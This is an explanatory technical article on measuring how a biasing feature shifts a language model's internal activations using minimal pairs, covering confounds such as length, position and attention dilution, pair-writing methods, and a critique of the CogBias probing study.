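# Measuring how a biasing feature shifts a language model's activations, using minimal pairs of inputs

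## Clean inputs, biased inputs and the difference in their activations

A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers and computes its answer from them. To see how a bias works inside the model, researchers run the model on two texts that differ in only one feature, record the numbers from both runs, and subtract one set from the other. The result measures how far, and in which direction, that feature moves the model's internal state. Researchers can detect a bias by comparing the model's two answers, and the difference in the numbers helps them locate it inside the model.

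A minimal pair (a term from linguistics) is two texts that differ only in the feature under study. The biasing feature is the part of the input that should not affect the answer. In each pair, the biased input contains this feature and the clean input does not.

### Two senses of "bias"

The word "bias" has two meanings in this literature. One is a cue that changes a model's output when it should not. Developers often use a language model as a judge to grade other models' answers. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added notes such as "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful" to answers without changing the text of the answers themselves. On a scale from 1 to 10, such notes lowered the average score given by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, by 1.56 points.

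The other sense concerns social groups. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) gives the pair "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". The biasing feature is the person's gender, and the pronoun is its marker, the word that carries it. Neither sentence is naturally the clean one, so the researcher has to choose, and the opposite choice would reverse the sign of every measured difference.

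The two cases also differ in whether a model should use the feature. A fair judge would ignore the reviewers' note, but any competent model has to keep track of "she", if only to write "her" in the next sentence. An internal difference between "he" and "she" is therefore a fault only when it affects something that gender should not, such as an estimate of the doctor's salary.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

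A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Each layer in turn then updates these vectors. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) examines the internals of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers and uses 3,072 numbers per token.

Each layer has two blocks, as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) sets out. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward block then works on each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector they received:

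x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream because each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it (*The Transformer Cookbook*, 2025). The picture comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). Each token has its own stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as starting with the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position, and attention at each token as drawing only on that token and the ones before it. Many current models instead supply the position inside the attention block.

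A hidden activation is the vector in one token's stream at one layer. The reading position is the token, or set of tokens, at which the researcher records it. Many studies use the last token because only its stream can contain information from the whole text.

To compare two vectors u and v, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

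Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect the cosine. In 3,072 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero.

### The displacement vector and its origins

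For pair number i, at one layer and one reading position, the displacement vector is

d_i = h(biased_i) − h(clean_i)

where h stands for the hidden activation. Xu and colleagues compute this difference at the last token, for every layer of the judge.

Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, every token before the edit has the same activation in both runs, and its displacement is zero. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the displacement at any layer is the difference between the two starting vectors plus the differences in what each block has added up to that layer.

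Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, used pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." The activations were read at the full stop, which is the same token in both sentences. The two full stops have identical vectors before the first layer runs, so any later difference must come from "star" or "planet". When Vicidomini dropped the full stop, the last token was the changed word itself, and the measurement separated true from false sentences slightly better than chance even before the first layer ran.

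Subtracting paired vectors predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each of ten pairs, including she–he, woman–man and Mary–John. They used static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. A single direction accounted for most of the variation in the ten differences, and they interpreted it as the direction of gender.

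However, the ten differences were not parallel. Bolukbasi and colleagues explained that each pair has its own associations, that some words have additional meanings, as in "man a station" or "grandfather a regulation", and that word counts from a finite body of text are noisy. All three problems also occur with language models.

In later models such as BERT, a word's vector depends on its sentence, so a pair of isolated words is no longer enough. Researchers turned to templates, which are fixed sentences with a slot for the marker. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) describes an early one from 2019, "[TARGET] is a [ATTRIBUTE]", in which "he" or "she" fills the first slot and an occupation the second. Later work used whole prompts. According to *Dialz* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025), Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2023 that one pair of contrasting prompts can capture a concept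 such as sentiment, and Zou and colleagues then used many pairs. Their aim was steering, which is changing a model's output by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. Measuring the shift requires only subtracting one input's activations from the other's and, usually, averaging the differences over all pairs to get the mean displacement.

### What subtraction removes and what it leaves

The reasoning behind the method treats an activation as a sum of parts:

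activation = content + biasing feature + confounds + interaction + noise

Written out for pair i, this becomes

h(clean_i) = c_i + k_i + e_i

h(biased_i) = c_i + b + k′_i + g_i + e′_i

The content c_i is everything the two texts share, and b is the part of the biasing feature's effect that is the same in every pair. The k terms stand for properties such as length, which are confounds when they differ systematically within pairs. The interaction g_i is the part of the feature's effect that depends on the pair's content. The noise e stands for incidental differences in wording that vary without pattern from one pair to the next. The model itself adds no noise apart from rounding, because it produces the same activations each time it processes the same text.

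Subtraction gives

d_i = b + (k′_i − k_i) + g_i + (e′_i − e_i)

Subtracting the clean input's activations from the biased input's removes the contribution of their shared content, however large, and of any other property with the same value in both texts, such as the same length. Properties that change together with the feature remain. If the reviewers' note always makes the input longer, every displacement contains the same length term, and averaging over more pairs shrinks the noise but not that term.

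The interaction also survives the subtraction. The effects of words in a transformer need not simply add up, and g_i includes every departure from addition. Its size has to be measured by experiment. In *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) subtracted activations for 150,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in 104 models, arguing that topic and meaning would cancel, and compared the differences by cosine. The differences were slightly more similar between pairs that were closer in meaning, which should not happen if only the grammatical error were left. The correlation was weak, and some of it may come from vocabulary that sentences illustrating the same error tend to share.

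Vicidomini's study contains a much starker case. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, the average difference between true and false statements pointed in partly opposite directions for affirmative and negated sentences, with a cosine of −0.415 between the two. If the two averages are equally long, someone who pooled both kinds of sentence would get a mean only a little over half as long as either, and might conclude that the model barely distinguishes true from false.

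### An example in three dimensions

In a simplified example, a model's activations have only three numbers, which are known to stand for the topic, the reviewers' verdict and the length of the input. A judge grades two equally long answers, one about physics and one about history. Both biased inputs include the same negative note. In pair A, the clean input includes a neutral note with the same number of tokens, while in pair B it has no note. The example assumes no interaction and no noise.

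| Pair | Clean input | Biased input | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (physics) | (4, 0, 6) | (4, 3, 6) | (0, 3, 0) |
| B (history) | (1, 0, 2) | (1, 3, 6) | (0, 3, 4) |

In pair A, the topic and the length both cancel, so the displacement contains only the verdict. In pair B, the topic cancels, but the displacement contains four units of length as well as three of verdict. Its magnitude is √(9 + 16) = 5, so its cosine with the verdict axis is 3/5, or 0.6. Averaging the two displacements gives (0, 3, 2), which halves pair B's length confound but doesn't remove it, and the cosine rises to about 0.83.

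If a researcher builds a thousand pairs like B, every displacement is (0, 3, 4) and the cosine between any two of them is 1. Consistency, the degree to which the displacements of different pairs point the same way, is at its maximum, but length still accounts for most of each displacement. In a real model, the thousands of coordinates have no labels, so the researcher can't tell from the vector alone which part comes from length and which from the verdict, and has to separate the two when writing the pairs.

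### Why pairs and not two collections of text

An easier design would collect one set of texts with the feature and another without it, average the activations in each set, and subtract. The arithmetic is the same as for pairs, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means. But c_i cancels exactly only when both inputs in a pair share it. If the sets are unmatched, any topic that is more common in one of them still affects the result. For example, subtracting the activations of the clean history input from those of the biased physics input in the table gives (3, 3, 4), in which topic contributes as much as the verdict.

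Random differences in topic between two sets of inputs would average out if the sets were large enough, but systematic differences would not. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors for ten concepts by subtracting an overall average from each concept's average activation, using data in which about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. The resulting vectors had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. Steering with them scored 0.306 on a benchmark, against 0.565 for vectors from data with a natural mix of topics, and removing the topic direction raised the score to 0.583. Because the skew was deliberate, these results indicate how much damage it can do but give little evidence of how often it occurs. Xenos and colleagues also point out that pairs remove only what their inputs share, so regular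 differences in style, format or length can remain.

Some researchers try to make pairs after the fact. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) starts from two unmatched sets and matches each activation in one with its nearest neighbour in the other, by cosine similarity, before subtracting. This should remove much of the unrelated content, but the neighbours still differ in unknown ways, whereas someone who writes a pair knows which words changed. Written pairs also give a separate displacement for each item, so a researcher can check whether the displacements agree. This check isn't possible when each set is averaged before subtracting, because that gives only one vector.

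### What a displacement can and cannot show

A displacement shows only that the model represents the two inputs differently at that layer and position. Almost any two different texts will produce a nonzero displacement. Hai and Li trained classifiers on activations from pairs like the two doctor sentences and measured them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The score was about 1.0 throughout, and they call the task trivially easy. In their example of a more realistic collection, where about 70% of sentences mention no demographic attribute, the same classifier on the same model scores 0.70. The score is lower because most of the sentences have no marker to detect, not because the model is less biased.

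A difference in activations does not establish that the model's answer changes too. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network. Van Koevering and Field, for example, took requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and added an instruction to sign off with a typically male or female name. A classifier could tell the gender of the name from the activations with an accuracy of 0.717, where guessing gives 0.5, yet the name had virtually no effect on the length, complexity or wording of the replies. The comparison is limited because these two results may well come from different models. The classifier worked on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, while their results on replies come from GPT-4 unless they state otherwise.

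The same gap appears in the one model Xu and colleagues studied, Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier using the model's activations could tell inputs with a negative edit from clean ones with an AUC of about 0.97. Predicting whether the judge would lower its score by at least a point was harder, with an AUC of 0.85 on familiar benchmarks and 0.82 on new ones. Many of the edits did not change the score at all.

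## Writing pairs that differ only in the biasing feature

Subtraction removes only what the two texts share, so most confounds enter the measurement when researchers write the pairs. They make pairs mainly by swapping a word, inserting a note, rewriting the prose, or giving the model opposite instructions.

### Exchanging a word

The smallest edit replaces one marker with another, as in "The man is a doctor" and "The woman is a doctor". The topic, the grammar and every other word stay the same. The edit changes the marker's whole meaning, along with incidental properties such as how common the word is. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes near-identical sentences like these as one of the two main types of fairness dataset. The other type is prompts, which researchers use to look for bias in what the model writes in reply.

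Templates make such pairs easy to produce. Hai and Li combined 44 professions, 20 traits and 20 activities with a few sentence frames each to make 340 contexts. They filled these with marker pairs such as "Christian colleague" and "Muslim colleague" to get 340 pairs for each of gender, race, religion and age.

However, the uniformity of templates affects the result. Hai and Li also had a language model paraphrase the sentences, and checked automatically that the paraphrases kept the marker. Paraphrasing reduced the distance between the two groups' activations, relative to the spread within each group, by 43% to 76% across the 12 combinations of model and attribute they tested. A classifier could still separate the groups almost perfectly. The lower ratio may mean that the groups moved closer together, or only that the sentences within each group became more varied. Either way, a distance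 measured on templates is a poor guide to the distance in ordinary text.

Adding "not" is a poor way to reverse a sentence, though the edit looks just as small. Vicidomini changed "star" to "planet" instead of writing "The Sun is not a star", partly because "not" adds a token and models represent negation separately. The direction that separated true from false affirmative statements ranked nearly all negated statements backwards, so a pair that differs by "not" would mix the change in truth with the change from affirmative to negated.

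The marker's position also matters. *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) used 100 pairs per concept, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and read the activation at the last token, which is the marker itself. The difference between the activations therefore includes the identity of the two words, as in Vicidomini's sentences without a full stop. This may not matter for steering, which was the paper's aim, but ending both sentences with the same words is safer for measurement.

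### Inserting a note

Here the researcher adds text to the original without changing it. For example, the clean input is a question and its answer, and the biased input adds "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful" after them. Four of the seven bias types that Xu and colleagues studied work this way, keeping the answer identical character for character. Besides the reviewers' verdict, they added a supposed author ("GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:"), a claim that someone had carefully revised the answer, and a description of the person who provided it, such as "an extremist".

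Inserting text keeps the content fixed more strictly than rewriting does, because nobody has to judge whether two versions of an answer are equally good. But it also changes the length of the input, the position of all the text after the insertion, and whether there is a note at all. A prefix such as "GPT-2:" shifts the whole answer to later positions, while a note at the end shifts only the text that follows it.

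### Rewriting the prose

Some features, such as tone or wordiness, run through a whole text, and no single word carries them. Van Koevering and Field wanted to know how models respond to styles of writing that sociolinguists associate with women or men. They had GPT-4 write two versions of each of their 427 workplace requests. One version gained hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and collective words ("our"), and the other lost them. One of their pairs reads:

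- "Compose an email to schedule a Mid-year review with your team"
- "Let's compose an email together to arrange our mid-year appraisal with our team"

In these pairs, the task stays fixed but almost everything else can vary. "Let's", "together" and "our" are the intended changes. But "schedule" has also become "arrange", "review" has become "appraisal", and "Mid-year" has lost its capital letter, and none of these changes is on the list of gendered features. Politeness, also not on the list, was 7 to 60 times higher in the versions with women-associated language. The activation shift between such pairs therefore reflects the whole change in style. To measure the effect of hedging alone, a researcher needs pairs that differ only in hedges.

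Having GPT-4 rewrite both sides is worth copying, because phrasing that GPT-4 tends to use in any text appears on both and tends to cancel. Zeng and colleagues similarly edited one starting image twice, once to make the person happier and once to make the person sadder. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, tested wordiness by having a language model add phrases to only the biased answer, so their displacement also contains any traces the editing model leaves.

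### Giving opposite instructions

The fourth method keeps the question the same and adds opposing advice to each member of the pair. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the advice before multiple-choice questions. The advice is either that items listed first "may deserve closer consideration" or that order "does not reliably indicate option quality".

Both inputs in a pair contain the same question and some guidance, but the guidance differs in content and therefore in wording. This method also changes what the researcher measures, because a reviewers' note is a cue that may sway the model, whereas guidance is an instruction about how to treat a cue. A model could represent the guidance clearly and still pick the first option as often as before.

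### Choosing the clean side

The clean side of a pair can have no marker, a neutral marker or the opposite marker.

| Clean side | Clean input | Biased input | What the displacement contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marker | An answer | The answer with a negative reviewers' note | The verdict, plus the effect of having any note |
| Neutral marker | "The person is a doctor." | "The woman is a doctor." | The stated gender, relative to whatever "person" suggests |
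| Opposite marker | "The man is a doctor." | "The woman is a doctor." | The difference between the two genders |

Xu and colleagues made both a negative and a positive version of each clean answer, and simple algebra with such triples brings out the difference between the choices. Let p be the effect of having any reviewers' note at all, including the extra length, and let v₋ and v₊ be the effects of the negative and positive verdicts. If the effects simply add up, then

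negative − clean = p + v₋

positive − clean = p + v₊

negative − positive = v₋ − v₊

If the clean version has no note, p stays in the result. If the negative and positive displacements then point nearly the same way, p probably dominates both, and neither should be called the direction of disapproval. Subtracting the positive version from the negative one removes p, but you can no longer tell whether praise or criticism moved the model more. Using a triple (no note, a positive note and a negative note) takes one extra run of the model per item and allows all three comparisons. The two notes should differ only in the verdict, but the examples in Xu and colleagues' paper also differ in the number, with 92% of reviewers finding the answer helpful and 87% finding it unhelpful.

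The word that marks a social group often can't be deleted, because a sentence about a doctor, for example, still needs a subject. The usual substitute is a neutral word like "person". Hai and Li tested whether such words lie halfway between the words for two groups, such as "man" and "woman". They put "person" and "individual" into the same sentence frames and measured where the neutral sentences fell along the line that best separates the two groups, for four attributes in six models.

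On a scale where the two groups' averages are at −1 and +1, the neutral sentences had a median distance of about 0.26 from the midpoint. A sentence at that distance is 0.74 from one group's average and 1.26 from the other's, so the second group appears 1.7 times as far from "person" as the first. The model may be biased toward treating one group as the default, or the difference may come from some other property of the word "person".

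In 22 of the 24 cases, the neutral sentences lay between the two groups. The exceptions were religion in two sizes of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, where the neutral sentences lay at about 1.1, beyond one group's average. Both religions then lie in the same direction from neutral, at distances of 0.1 and 2.1. A researcher who used "person" as the clean side would find almost no displacement for one religion and a large one for the other, although the distance between the two religions does not depend on the clean side.

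An opposite marker is better for testing how a model separates two groups. Testing which group the model treats as the exception requires a neutral marker, but the result depends on the neutral word, so it is worth trying several.

### How a debiasing instruction misled the CogBias study

Huang and colleagues looked in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors such as giving too much weight to a vivid example. They sorted the biases into four families: judgment biases, which distort estimates and decisions; information-processing biases, which arise from how information is presented; social biases, such as relying on stereotypes; and response biases, which are habits such as picking the first option. For each family, they recorded activations at the prompt's last token in all 80 layers and trained probes (simple classifiers) to tell biased inputs from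 control inputs.

In the first design, only the control inputs had a debiasing instruction. In one judgment item, the model acts as a supply chain manager and estimates how likely a new piece of diagnostic equipment is to fail. The item includes a vivid example meant to trigger the bias: "Recently, MedEquip Corp faced a major setback when their tool failed." The control input is the same text preceded by an instruction that begins "Think carefully and base your decision only on the objective facts". The probes exceeded 99% accuracy in every family.

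Huang and colleagues concluded that the probes were detecting the instruction. In this sample pair, the probes could detect nothing else, because both inputs contain the sentence about MedEquip. Subtracting the activations cancels the trigger, so the displacement is only the effect of removing an instruction.

The probes' accuracy at the first layer alerted them, because a model has done little to interpret the text by that point. They describe this layer as containing only the tokens' starting vectors. That can't be quite right, because both prompts in the sample pair end in the same words, so attention must have run at least once before any probe could tell their last tokens apart. But one round of attention is enough to bring in traces of a fixed instruction, so the accuracy at this layer is still a useful warning sign. The probes also reached 100% accuracy at layer 40 for all 30 types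 of judgment bias, which would be surprising if they were responding to 30 different biases.

The second design put parallel guidance in both inputs of a pair, under the same heading and with the same number of tokens. One input encouraged the model to trust a heuristic, or rule of thumb, and the other told it not to.

| Family | Guidance on the biased side | Guidance on the control side |
|---|---|---|
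| Judgment | Earlier examples "often provide reliable indicators of future performance" | They "do not reliably predict future performance" |
| Information processing | Vivid events "often feel more frequent or likely than they actually are" | Ease of recall "does not reliably reflect true frequency or likelihood" |
| Social | Demographic information and social context "often provide useful cues" | They "do not reliably predict individual behavior" |
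| Response | Items listed first "often feel more prominent" | Order "does not reliably indicate option quality" |

The probes remained very accurate. These are the average accuracies in percent:

| Family | Instruction on control side only: Llama | Qwen | Guidance on both sides: Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 99.99 | 99.97 | 99.82 | 99.82 |
| Information processing | 99.40 | 99.75 | 98.43 | 97.91 |
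| Social | 99.73 | 99.56 | 93.83 | 93.91 |
| Response | 99.91 | 99.94 | 99.59 | 98.80 |

Huang and colleagues take the continued high accuracy as strong evidence that the models represent the biases themselves. That is hard to accept, because near-perfect accuracy had made them suspicious of the first design. The parallel guidance rules out the explanation that the probes detect whether an instruction is present, but it leaves open what else they might detect.

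The early-layer warning sign has not clearly gone away either. The layout of the results suggests that the averages run over all 80 layers. If so, an average accuracy of 99.82% means that the layers' shortfalls from 100% add up to 80 × 0.18 = 14.4 percentage points, so every layer's accuracy was at least 85.6%. The probes for judgment biases would then have done well at the first layer in the second design too. For social biases, Llama's best layer was layer 2.

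Their other evidence is the cosine similarity between the directions they found at different layers for judgment biases. When only one side of each pair had the instruction, the mean similarity between different layers was 0.18 for Llama and 0.14 for Qwen, and they describe a block pattern that they consider typical of surface cues. When both sides had guidance, the similarity was below 0.3 for distant layers and exceeded 0.7 only for neighbouring layers between 35 and 45. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a drop in similarity, and so as a sign that the probes had moved from a surface cue to something specific to each layer. But the means of 0.18 and 0.14 were already below the upper limit of 0.3 reported for distant layers, so the published numbers don't establish that similarity dropped.

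They also tested probes trained on one model on the other, where accuracy fell to about 50%, or chance. They count this against the first design, but for the second they attribute it to each model representing bias in its own way. Neither conclusion follows, because nothing makes two separately trained models use the same coordinates for the same feature, so a probe would fail on the other model whatever it had detected.

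### Why the second design is still not minimal

In all four families, the guidance contains "not reliably" on the control side and "often" on the biased side. A probe could therefore reach perfect accuracy by detecting the negation, which Vicidomini's results indicate models represent strongly. Testing on held-out pairs wouldn't reveal the problem, because each side's guidance appears to be the same for every item in a family. If so, all 3,000 pairs for judgment biases share a single contrast in wording.

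Another problem with the information-processing pair is that its biased side already warns against the heuristic, by saying that vivid events feel more likely "than they actually are". The two sides give nearly the same advice, yet the probes separated them with about 98% accuracy. This is probably the study's best evidence that the probes could separate a pair by wording alone.

Negation can be balanced against advice by writing four versions of the guidance:

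- "Trust the order of the options."
- "Do not distrust the order of the options."
- "Distrust the order of the options."
- "Do not trust the order of the options."

Each kind of advice now appears once with "not" and once without. Subtracting the average for the last two from the average for the first two removes the overall effects of "not", "trust" and "distrust", because each word appears once on each side of the subtraction. Interactions between the words remain, which is a reason to repeat the exercise with several quite different wordings.

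Even with perfectly balanced guidance, these pairs would measure the effect of advice about a bias, not of the bias itself. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question with the same trigger, so the trigger's effect cancels except where the guidance changes how the model uses it. Consistent with this interpretation, steering with the resulting directions reduced biased answers no more reliably than steering with random directions.

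The same study contains pairs that come closer to differing only in the trigger. To measure the models' behaviour, Huang and colleagues asked them to estimate the chance that a planned line of eco-friendly cleaning products would succeed, with and without a sentence about a rival whose similar line had done well. Across all the judgment items, triggers of various kinds moved the models' average estimates by 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points. Because the prompt with the trigger is also a whole sentence longer, the clean prompt would need a harmless sentence of the same kind before anyone subtracted activations.

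The trigger also may not count as a biasing feature. A rival's success is weak evidence that similar products sell, so a sensible forecaster might raise the estimate a little. An arbitrary number shown before the question would be a cleaner trigger because it has no bearing on the answer.

### Checking the pairs

Some published datasets contain badly built pairs. For *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), a set of sentence pairs for measuring stereotypes, crowdworkers wrote a sentence about a historically disadvantaged group, then copied it and substituted a contrasting advantaged group. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021) examined this dataset and three similar ones, and found pairs with grammatical errors, pairs that changed more than the group, and pairs whose two groups were not real counterparts. Often it was unclear what stereotype a pair was meant to test. These datasets were designed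 for comparing models' outputs, but stray errors affect activations too.

The first check is automatic. A script runs both texts through the tokenizer of the model under study, aligns the two sequences, and lists every token inserted, deleted or replaced. Exchanging one word should produce one replacement, and adding a note should produce one insertion. A rewrite will produce a long list, and a person has to sort the intended changes from the others. Van Koevering and Field searched their rewritten requests for hedges, tag questions and the other features, and confirmed that these were more frequent in the intended versions. Such a search shows whether the intended changes are present, but it can't detect unintended ones, such as "appraisal" for "review".

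The lists are more useful when combined by counting, over all the pairs, how often each token occurs only on the biased side and how often only on the clean side. In the second CogBias design, "often" and "not" would have topped this count. A stricter check is to remove the intended markers from the texts and train a simple classifier on the remaining word counts. If the classifier can still separate biased from clean inputs, the pairs contain an unintended regular difference.

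Software can't judge whether two texts mean the same thing, so the next check needs human raters. They should not know which text is biased or what the study is about, and they should see the two texts in random order. Van Koevering and Field showed raters 60 of their rewritten requests next to the originals, and for 57 of them, a majority judged that both versions asked for the same task. With only 60 pairs, the true share could lie between about 86% and 98%. The raters compared each rewrite with its original, not with the opposite rewrite of the same request. Two rewrites can each stay close to the original and still differ from each other, and that difference enters the displacement.

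A common mistake comes at the next step. Researchers compare the ratings of the two sides, find no statistically significant difference, and conclude that the sides are equal. But a small or noisy sample will often produce no significant difference even when there is a real one. An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. The researcher decides in advance on the largest difference that would not matter, called the margin δ, and then asks whether the data rule out anything larger. With D̄ as the average difference in ratings within pairs, SE as its standard error and t as the one-sided 5% critical value, the two sides count as equivalent if

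D̄ − t·SE > −δ and D̄ + t·SE < δ

In other words, the whole 90% confidence interval has to lie between −δ and δ.

The realism ratings from Van Koevering and Field can illustrate the difference, although they compare two separate groups of texts and not the members of pairs. On a five-point scale, 54 rewritten requests averaged 3.84 and 20 real ones averaged 4.37, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 in both groups. Suppose that each text had received only one rating. The gap of 0.53 would have a standard error of 0.32, and an ordinary test would give a p-value of about 0.10, which is not significant. The 90% interval, however, would run from about 0 to 1.06. With a margin of half a point, nobody could call the two groups equally realistic. (Three people rated the texts, so the real evidence for a gap is stronger than this.)

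Showing that the two sides of the pairs are equivalent takes more data than many studies collect. If rating differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 1 point and the equivalence margin is 0.3 points, the test needs nearly 100 rated pairs to have an 80% chance of passing when the two sides are equal. Equal ratings also don't guarantee equal activations, since differences that people overlook may still affect the model's activations.

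Finally, filling templates automatically produces some sentences that are ungrammatical or that nobody would write. Replacing "young" with "elderly" in "a young employee" gives "a elderly employee", and correcting the article makes the pair differ in two words. Other sentences make sense with only one of the markers, such as "The man is pregnant" next to "The woman is pregnant". If one side is odd more often than the other, the mean displacement will include a component for oddness. Researchers should remove both members of a faulty pair, under rules written before anyone looks at the activations. Zeng and colleagues inspected all their image pairs by hand and remade the failures, fewer than 5%. Remaking pairs preserves the range of content better than deleting them.

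People should decide which sentences are implausible, because using a language model to filter pairs about social groups can remove the bias under study. A model may give "She is a mechanic" a low probability because it associates mechanics with men. A filter that drops every pair containing a low-probability sentence would then delete the pairs in which the bias is strongest. Researchers should report how many pairs they removed and what those pairs were about.

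## Keeping token length and position the same

Adding a reviewers' note or the word "not" makes one input in a pair longer than the other. The extra tokens change the activations of every token after them, whatever the added words mean. Averaging can't remove this effect when the biased input is always the longer one.

### How extra tokens dilute attention

A layer's attention block runs several computations, called heads, side by side. For each token, a head gives that token and every earlier one a score ℓ_j and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

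a_j = exp(ℓ_j) / Σ_k exp(ℓ_k)

An attention head's output is a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens it attends to. The weights add up to 1, so any weight on new tokens reduces the total weight on the old ones.

Suppose the final token of a prompt spreads its attention equally over 100 tokens, so each gets 1%. Adding a 20-token note raises the count to 120, so each original token now gets 0.83% and the note gets 16.7% in total.

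More generally, let o be the head's output without the note, s the note's share of the attention, and v_note the weighted average of the note's own vectors. If the old tokens' scores and vectors stay the same, the output shifts by

o′ − o = s·(v_note − o)

The term s·v_note depends on the note's wording. The term −s·o appears with any note that takes the same share, but it depends on the original text, so the effect of length differs slightly between pairs. If the clean input has a neutral note with the same share, the −s·o terms cancel and the difference between the two inputs is s·(v_biased − v_neutral).

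The share also depends on the length of the original text. If attention is spread equally, a 20-token note after 1,000 tokens gets only 2% of it. Adding "not" to "The Sun is hot.", which has five tokens counting the full stop, gives the new word 16.7%. One short word can therefore dilute the attention on the other tokens as much as a 20-token note after 100 tokens.

Real attention weights are far from equal. Many heads give most of their weight to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, found a head in Qwen2.5-3B that gave the first token 99% of its weight on average. A note has little attention to dilute in such a head, while another head may attend mostly to the note. The equal-weight figures are therefore only a rough guide to the size of the problem.

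### How position reaches the activations

An inserted note also moves every token after it to a later position. In older models such as GPT-2, whose starting vectors include the position, this changes the activations directly.

Most current models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE) instead. RoPE rotates the vectors that produce the attention scores by an angle proportional to each token's position. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) explains that the rotations combine so that the score between tokens i and j depends on their positions only through the distance i − j. Moving a whole passage 20 places along leaves all the distances within it unchanged, but its absolute position may still matter.

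Ruscio and colleagues identify two ways that a token's absolute position still affects a model's activations. One is through the sum in the denominator of the attention weights. Counting positions from zero, this sum has i + 1 terms for the token at position i, so the token's attention weights depend on i even if every score depends only on distance. The other is through the residual stream, which picks up traces of position in earlier layers and passes them to later ones.

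The first token can attend only to itself, so its activation at every layer depends only on which token it is. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B put the same start marker before every text, and in both models the marker's activation was identical across prompts and about 14 times as long as a typical activation later in the text. Qwen2.5 adds no start marker, so the first word of the text becomes the attention sink, and some heads pass information about that word's identity to later tokens. Adding a prefix like "GPT-4:" therefore changes the vector that many heads read from. This problem affects bare sentences but not chat formats that open every prompt with the same tokens.

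Ruscio and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in attention scores absolute position explains beyond what distance explains. Averaged over all heads, absolute position explained only an additional 1.4% to 1.8% in the three main models, but the effect was concentrated at the start of the text. In Llama-3.2-3B it was about 30% for the first five positions, 8% for the next seven, 3% from there to position 25, and under 2% after that. Template sentences such as "She is a doctor" fall entirely within the first 25 tokens, where a one-token mismatch is likely to matter most.

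These percentages describe attention scores, not the size of the resulting displacement. The division between the two sources is also rough. A denominator cannot change the scores it is computed from, so it can affect scores only in later layers, through the residual stream.

Some researchers have tried to isolate the part of an activation that comes from position. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) splits the activation at position t into two parts:

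h_t = p_t + c_t

The vector p_t is the same for all inputs, while c_t depends on the text. If adding an m-token note moves the reading position from t to t + m, the displacement includes p_(t+m) − p_t. This difference is the same in every pair with the same t and m, so it looks exactly like a consistent effect of the biasing feature.

A researcher could estimate p_t by averaging activations over many unrelated texts, then subtract the estimate. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) averaged activations over 2,000 random strings and found individual coordinates that change steadily with position. This correction removes the average effect of position, but not the dilution of a particular text by a particular note. Deleting a single "position direction" is unlikely to be enough either. When Ruscio and colleagues removed the direction that best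 predicted position in Llama-3.2-1B, the position effect in the attention scores fell by only 3%.

### Where to read the activations

The reading position determines which of these effects enter the displacement.

| Reading position | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | It can draw on the whole input | Its position differs whenever the lengths differ |
| Changed token | Its position matches if nothing earlier changed | The displacement includes the identity of the two markers |
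| Shared ending | It gives several matched words per pair | After an insertion, all of them are at different positions |
| Mean over all tokens | Nobody has to choose a token | The marker's own tokens and the first token can dominate |

If both inputs end with the same token, the displacement at that token before the first layer is exactly zero in a model with RoPE. This shows only that the final tokens match, not that the inputs have the same length. For example, the full stop is the fifth token of "The Sun is hot." and the sixth token of "The Sun is not hot.", so from the first layer on, its activation depends on six tokens in the second sentence instead of five. In GPT-2, the difference would appear before the first layer because the two positions have different vectors. Researchers therefore have to compare token counts as well as final tokens.

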